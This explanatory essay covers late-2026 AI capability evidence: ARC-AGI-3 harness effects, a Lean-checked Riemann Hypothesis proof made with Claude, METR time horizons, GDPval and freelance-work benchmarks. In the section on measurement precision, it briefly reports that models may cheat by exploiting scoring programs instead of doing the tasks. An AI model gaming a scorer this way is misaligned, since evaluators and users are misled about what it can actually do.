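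People are still cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Chollet's paper also discussed computational and energy efficiency, but the ARC-AGI-3 score includes neither.

### What each harness remembers

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model retains between moves. OpenAI had described the problem in July, after investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only its visible reply, including any notes it wrote. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures fit within that limit, while a game can last for hundreds of moves.

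OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and "compaction" summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but noted that Opus 5 had run under the official harness's limits. The two scores also come from different games, because ARC Prize's official scores never use the public set, which is easier.

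The Provider Adapter harness helps Astra in the same two ways. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have little private reasoning to retain, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from a better record of earlier moves. A model that can't reason privately may also do more of its thinking in the notes, which carry over to the next turn. That could explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

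ARC Prize originally wanted its official scores to come from models without special harnesses. In its early tests, a harness built by Duke University researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had designed the harness around a few known games, so ARC Prize concluded that such scores partly measure the designers' intelligence. That is a good reason to exclude strategies written for particular games, but not to exclude retained reasoning or compaction, which contain no information about any game.

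ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that interface. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features that any customer can call.

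The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The right figures for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol are 62.7% and 7.8%, as TNW says, although many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Even the Standard harness isn't completely neutral, because it favours models that happen to write good notes over models trained to rely on retained reasoning.

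### New rules or a familiar kind of game

Before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The way Astra played supports that view. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were and how they worked. One note set out a three-step plan: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, then shorten the first to length 1. Astra had never seen the games, so it couldn't have memorised their solutions, and a model that had merely memorised solutions would have no use for such notes.

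But Astra may have had a lot of practice on similar games. OpenAI was studying ARC-AGI-3 closely by July 2026, and the format had been public since the summer of 2025, when ARC Prize released three games for a preview contest. A developer could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and reward a model for exploring them efficiently. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, but no one could tell from the ARC-AGI-3 score whether it had.

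The best evidence on the question comes from Opus 5's results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two models it had far outscored on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. This is roughly what one would expect from training on a particular kind of game.

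Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress in programming, where developers first got their models to master the popular benchmarks and then widened the training until the models were good at programming in general.

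The score can't settle this because counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, while Chollet's ratio also includes earlier practice. The human testers had experience too, since many adults have played video games, but a model can go through more games in training than a person could play in a lifetime. ARC is meant to avoid this problem by making practice useless. To the extent that practice helps, a model can be very efficient within a game because of training that Chollet's definition would count against it.

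Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can quickly work out new rules in small, orderly worlds, but weaker evidence that it could do so in situations unlike anything in its training. Aguilera Briones similarly objects that the whole ARC series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that its developer trained to solve such puzzles, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a moderately good ARC score doesn't require general ability. However, no system that small is known to have come near Astra's results on the games.

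### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra a step change and a milestone, but Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and their mechanics are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal, which the player has to discover. Learning to run a shop, by contrast, involves customers who change their minds, conflicting goals, and mistakes that only show up months later.

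Chollet proposed a different criterion in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Passing a single benchmark cannot show that this has happened, because someone may still think of another such task. But each failed attempt to find one makes it less likely that any remain. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months with the adapter.

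Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, so the adapter score can no longer distinguish later models, although the Standard score still can. ARC Prize said in September that it was exploring what the next generation of benchmarks should test, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves or their successors) and open-ended innovation. Neither is easy for most people, so a benchmark built on them would no longer consist of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

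## The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and other mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of most benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has published. The most famous of them was the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

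### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Riemann studied them through the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part (in $3+4i$ the real part is 3). The sum has a finite value only if the real part of $s$ is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other value except $s=1$. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these "trivial" zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains.

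Each of these zeros adds an error to the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to $x$, and its real part determines how fast that error grows. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the true count and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the hypothesis guarantees that it is off by less than 550. The true count is 78,498. Computers had already confirmed that more than ten trillion zeros lie where Riemann predicted, but there are infinitely many, and a proof has to cover all of them.

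### The four checks

Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author has to write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and then cite the rule that turns $2m+2n$ into $2(m+n)$. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the kernel is conventional software, so the check doesn't depend on another language model.

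The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Mathlib is a library of mathematics that volunteers have already written in Lean. The certificate rests on four criteria:

1. The formal statement has to be the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people care about. If someone forgot to exclude the trivial zeros, the formal statement would be false, and a different slip could make it easy to prove. Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted.
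2. The code has to compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without an error. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw export of the proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. A long program could redefine the zeta function somewhere and then prove something trivial under the right name. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that.
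4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them also have a mathematical guarantee that, as long as set theory itself is sound, they will never let an invalid proof through. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT made further checks and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge therefore hadn't included the hypothesis as an assumption. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, noted that a few of the slowest runs were unfinished on 22 November, but no checker had rejected the proof. Maier also noted that the extension Alpöge calls the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis covers only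 one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The proof could still be wrong if all the checkers had bugs that let the same error through, or if the experts had misread Mathlib's definition, but both are very unlikely. A self-described graduate student in physics claimed to have found a fatal flaw, but the experts' checks have all supported the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes how her claim spread among people who regard recent AI progress as hype.

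### A proof that nobody could explain

A Lean proof can be valid without making sense to a reader. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

Many mathematicians were unhappy about this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the proof doesn't explain this at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. In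 The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

Much of the code turned out to be unnecessary. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called it "full of garbage" and said he had been joking about a written version of over 250,000 pages. Volunteers tried to delete the parts that the final theorem didn't use, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

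On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000 lines, 0.4% of the original. Claude wrote all the code. Sernau said the method was to unfold the definitions into one long flat proof, simplify it across the old file boundaries, and then repackage it. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). With help from three companies' models, he has also written a 265-page account of the ideas, although several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can follow.

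The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Another HeadTopics summary, which misnames the proof's author, reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active ones.

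### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an easier analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems. Stepanov needed to show that such a curve can't have too many points. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting a zero that occurs $m$ times as $m$ zeros. If someone can construct a polynomial that vanishes $m$ times at each of the curve's $N$ points, then $mN \le d$, so $N \le d/m$. For example, if $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 10$, the curve has at most 100 points.

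Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift substitutes for one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts.

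According to Alpöge's note, the work ran from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related result, to 16 November. He says he saw that two ideas that worked in a simplified setting should be combined, and that he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes. Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Maier credits Claude, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge. In the extract that Mowshowitz published in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to it and credits Claude only with its length. In a footnote, he warns that his description of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

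Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he released the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it. This doesn't affect the proof's validity, which strangers have checked, but the account of who did what depends on his word, and an employee may be inclined to give Claude generous credit. He can't yet explain the argument, so he couldn't have dictated it, which is some evidence that he didn't exaggerate Claude's role much.

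His guidance probably mattered too. In August, Anthropic employees had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and, after it failed, told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). It worked for a day and a half, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens. It raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Three months later, with an exceptional number theorist choosing the direction, Claude proved the hypothesis. The comparison is rough, because the available models and the published mathematics had both improved.

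A person working alone may also have come close to a proof. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished, roughly 900-page proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report in which Conrad, once Masullo's thesis adviser, considers the draft credible and says it takes a completely different approach. If the proof holds up, the problem was within human ability, although Alpöge and Claude needed only about six weeks.

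### The results before and after

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Astra's score is for a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain only a small part of the gain, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

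Results on open problems followed a similar course, but mathematicians have checked some more thoroughly than others. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution, for fluids under an outside force, to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite values. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats the problem as solved and reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. But Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, published around the same time, said it was not yet clear whether OpenAI's result was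 correct.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results). Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and in November mathematicians were still working out which were correct and important. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1.

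The pace has not slowed since. OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced proofs about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation whose relation poses a question similar to P versus NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks for the first time that a solution to P versus NP might be near.

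### From theorems to general ability

These results are hard to explain as imitation. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the November proof was that it used something "completely different". Few people have studied it closely enough to confirm this, but Claude evidently did more than retrieve a known argument.

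The proof also surprised almost everyone. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected one around 2035, and in October Tao had suggested 2050. Legg, the DeepMind scientist, raised his forecast for AGI that month. But a surprising result isn't necessarily strong evidence of generality, because its strength as evidence depends on which other explanations remain possible.

Suppose that, before the proof, someone gives a 40% chance that the model mostly imitates text, a 40% chance that it is very strong wherever a computer can check the answer but weak elsewhere, and a 20% chance that it is general. Suppose also that the chance of such a proof is 0.1% under the first explanation and 10% under each of the others. All these figures are invented. After the proof, the probabilities are about 1%, 66% and 33%. The general explanation has become more likely only because the first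 is nearly ruled out, and the strong-but-narrow explanation is still twice as likely as the general one.

That explanation is worth taking seriously because proofs suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The kernel can score any number of formal proofs without human help, and a plausible but faulty proof gets no reward. Models can also turn ordinary mathematics into formal proofs themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Alpöge's announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used, so outsiders can't tell how much of this training it had received.

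The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI. Many other tasks have no such test. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Writing is also hard to test. In a roundup from the week after the proof, Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems remained remarkably bad at it, but he also quoted Hendrycks, who thought Google's new Gemini Neon was great at it. No proof checker can settle such disagreements, which also makes it difficult to train a model to write well.

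Automatic checking can't explain everything, though, because the kernel can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is worth proving. A proof with 100 steps and ten sensible options at each has $10^{100}$ possible routes, too many for any computer to try. Finding a good route takes a sense of which ideas are promising. Alpöge supplied part of that, and Claude seems to have supplied a lot of it too. This kind of judgement could be useful well outside mathematics, but so far the evidence that Claude has it comes from a field where it could practise with instant feedback.

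Sciences that need experiments are a harder test. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in September that much of science is engineering plus mathematics, and that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* disagrees, arguing that physics ultimately needs experiments to decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. The essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed to produce one after decades of work, so this example proves little.

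The speed of feedback is a stronger argument. One of the independent checkers checked all of Alpöge's original proof in about three and a quarter minutes. At that rate it could check about 160,000 proofs of the same length in a year, while a laboratory experiment that takes three months could be run only four times. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, and models can simulate some of them, but simulations have to be checked against real experiments.

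## How long a task AI can finish, and how much paid work it can do

Most paid work takes a person hours or days, and its quality is harder to judge than that of a mathematical proof, which a computer can check in minutes. The best-known attempt to measure AI on longer work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. The model is typically several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

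### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at 3 seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. An 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The calculation has four steps:

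1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The model attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
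4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ the length of the task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the one that Epoch AI's index uses.

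Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. For the curve to pass through both points, $\beta \ln(289/27)$ must equal $\ln 4$, so $\beta$ is about 0.58. A 40-hour task lasts 2,400 minutes, and $\ln(2400/289)$ is about 2.12, so the curve gives a success rate of about 22%. This figure is an illustration based on a late-2025 model, not a measurement, because the suite had no tasks that long.

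The answer also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considered a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Under that model, Opus 4.5's success rate would halve every 289 minutes, and its chance of finishing a 40-hour task would be $2^{-2400/289}$, or about 0.3%. Both curves give a 50% success rate at 289 minutes, but they differ by a factor of about 70 at 40 hours.

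In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed. He found it strange to rate a problem by how long people need to solve it and a model by the problems it gets right half the time. Ord likewise notes that AI struggles with some simple spatial tasks that people do quickly, and would need very little time for other tasks that would take people extremely long. Within METR's suite, though, human time is a good guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. The objection is much stronger against applying the horizon to other kinds of work.

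### From two seconds to a working week

The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file. The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's report on METR's update of 20 November 2026. METR changed its tasks over this period, so neighbouring rows are not exactly comparable.

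| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

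Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update. If a working week is 40 hours, the step from Opus 4.6 to Astra implies a doubling about every four months, close to Faisal's figure.

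Progress has also been faster than an informed forecast predicted. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Astra's horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, is at about the top of her original range. Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the recent rate, the roughly two more doublings needed to reach it would take until spring 2027.

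Reliability has improved less clearly. Metavert lists 80% horizons of about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of about 40%, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, so the difference may be partly noise, but the smaller increase matters more to anyone who wants to give a model work without supervising it.

### How precise the numbers are

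METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The task suite was nearly saturated, since Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. Cotra adds that the suite had few very long tasks, and that estimates of how long humans take to do them were more often guesses. In May 2026 METR said all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

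The November update added much longer tasks. Their human times are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. The estimate of a working week for Astra is therefore better than the old suite could have given, but still rough.

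Horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and this lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.5, the new suite and the correction together left the 50% horizon almost unchanged but raised the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 49. With the new values, the curve implies a 16% success rate on a 40-hour task instead of 22%.

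Another problem is that a model may cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and its reviewers decide how to score them. They could count a cheating run as a failure or a success, or leave it out, and a model that cheats often would have a different horizon under each rule.

The human times are uncertain even for tasks that people did attempt. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded, and METR averaged only the successful ones. If slower people tend to give up, this understates how long the tasks take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,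 putting Opus 4.5's anywhere from 2 to 11 hours.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

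Even if the slope of the straight line on METR's chart is reliable, ability may have grown faster in some periods than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both steps multiply the length by ten.

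### From tidy tasks to ordinary work

METR hires people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed a few fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between 2 and 8 hours of work by someone who knows the code.

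The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software can score every task, that none involves working with other people or AI agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. His conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about the automation of knowledge work goes too far. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The rate of improvement may therefore apply to real work better than the task lengths themselves do. But software can score even the messiest of these tasks, and they are still much tidier than most jobs.

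Time horizons vary greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, as in the benchmark OSWorld, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These figures are from mid-2025 and some rest on rough data, but they are a good reason not to estimate one field's horizon from another's.

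OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks from a real workplace. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

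Fitting a curve like METR's to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. These are rough estimates because they use the middle of each range as the task length. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is nearly 20 times longer than two hours. The difference between insiders and contractors could explain much of that gap, and nearly all of it if the difference is at the upper end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

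Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons instead. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is growing. The rough curves partly support him. On those curves, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while its 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are much less certain because they require extrapolating far below the two-hour tasks. Still, OpenAI's data are consistent with models succeeding more often at longer tasks without becoming reliable on short ones at the same pace.

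### Two tests of paid work with very different scores

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals directly instead of measuring time horizons. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a financial spreadsheet. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

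In the first GDPval results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 reached 38.8%, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress as roughly linear, which can be consistent with METR's exponential trend in time horizons. On a logistic curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.5, each doubling of the horizon adds about 10 percentage points to the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, near the middle of the curve. Regular doublings would then produce roughly linear gains on GDPval until scores got close to the top.

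*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) appeared at about the same time and seemed to show the opposite. It tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product videos, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

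The same model matched professionals on 39% of one set of tasks and could complete under 2% of another, partly because the kind of work differs. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require a model to edit video, design in three dimensions or check how something looks. GDPval also supplies the necessary files and context up front.

The scoring rules differ too. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the model's despite a small mistake, because the professional's report has faults of its own, but a client can't use an animation with a missing scene. As in the dispute over emergent abilities, such all-or-nothing scoring can keep a model's score near zero even when most of its work is good. Small improvements in each part of a project could then raise the score quickly.

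Both tests are closer to paid work than METR's tasks, and together they show how much results depend on the work chosen. Each GDPval task is a single well-specified assignment, so high scores are poor evidence that a model could do a whole job. The index's low scores come from models a year older than Astra, so they can't show what the newest systems can do.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

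Another way to test whether AI helps with real work is to time people using it. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly selected the tasks on which the developers could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

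Most of the developers used tools built on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, so a model with a horizon that long could still give these developers no benefit. One reason is that the developers, unlike contractors, knew their projects extremely well. A task that takes a maintainer two hours might take a newcomer more than ten. Explaining the background to the model and correcting its code could easily take the developers longer than writing the code themselves.

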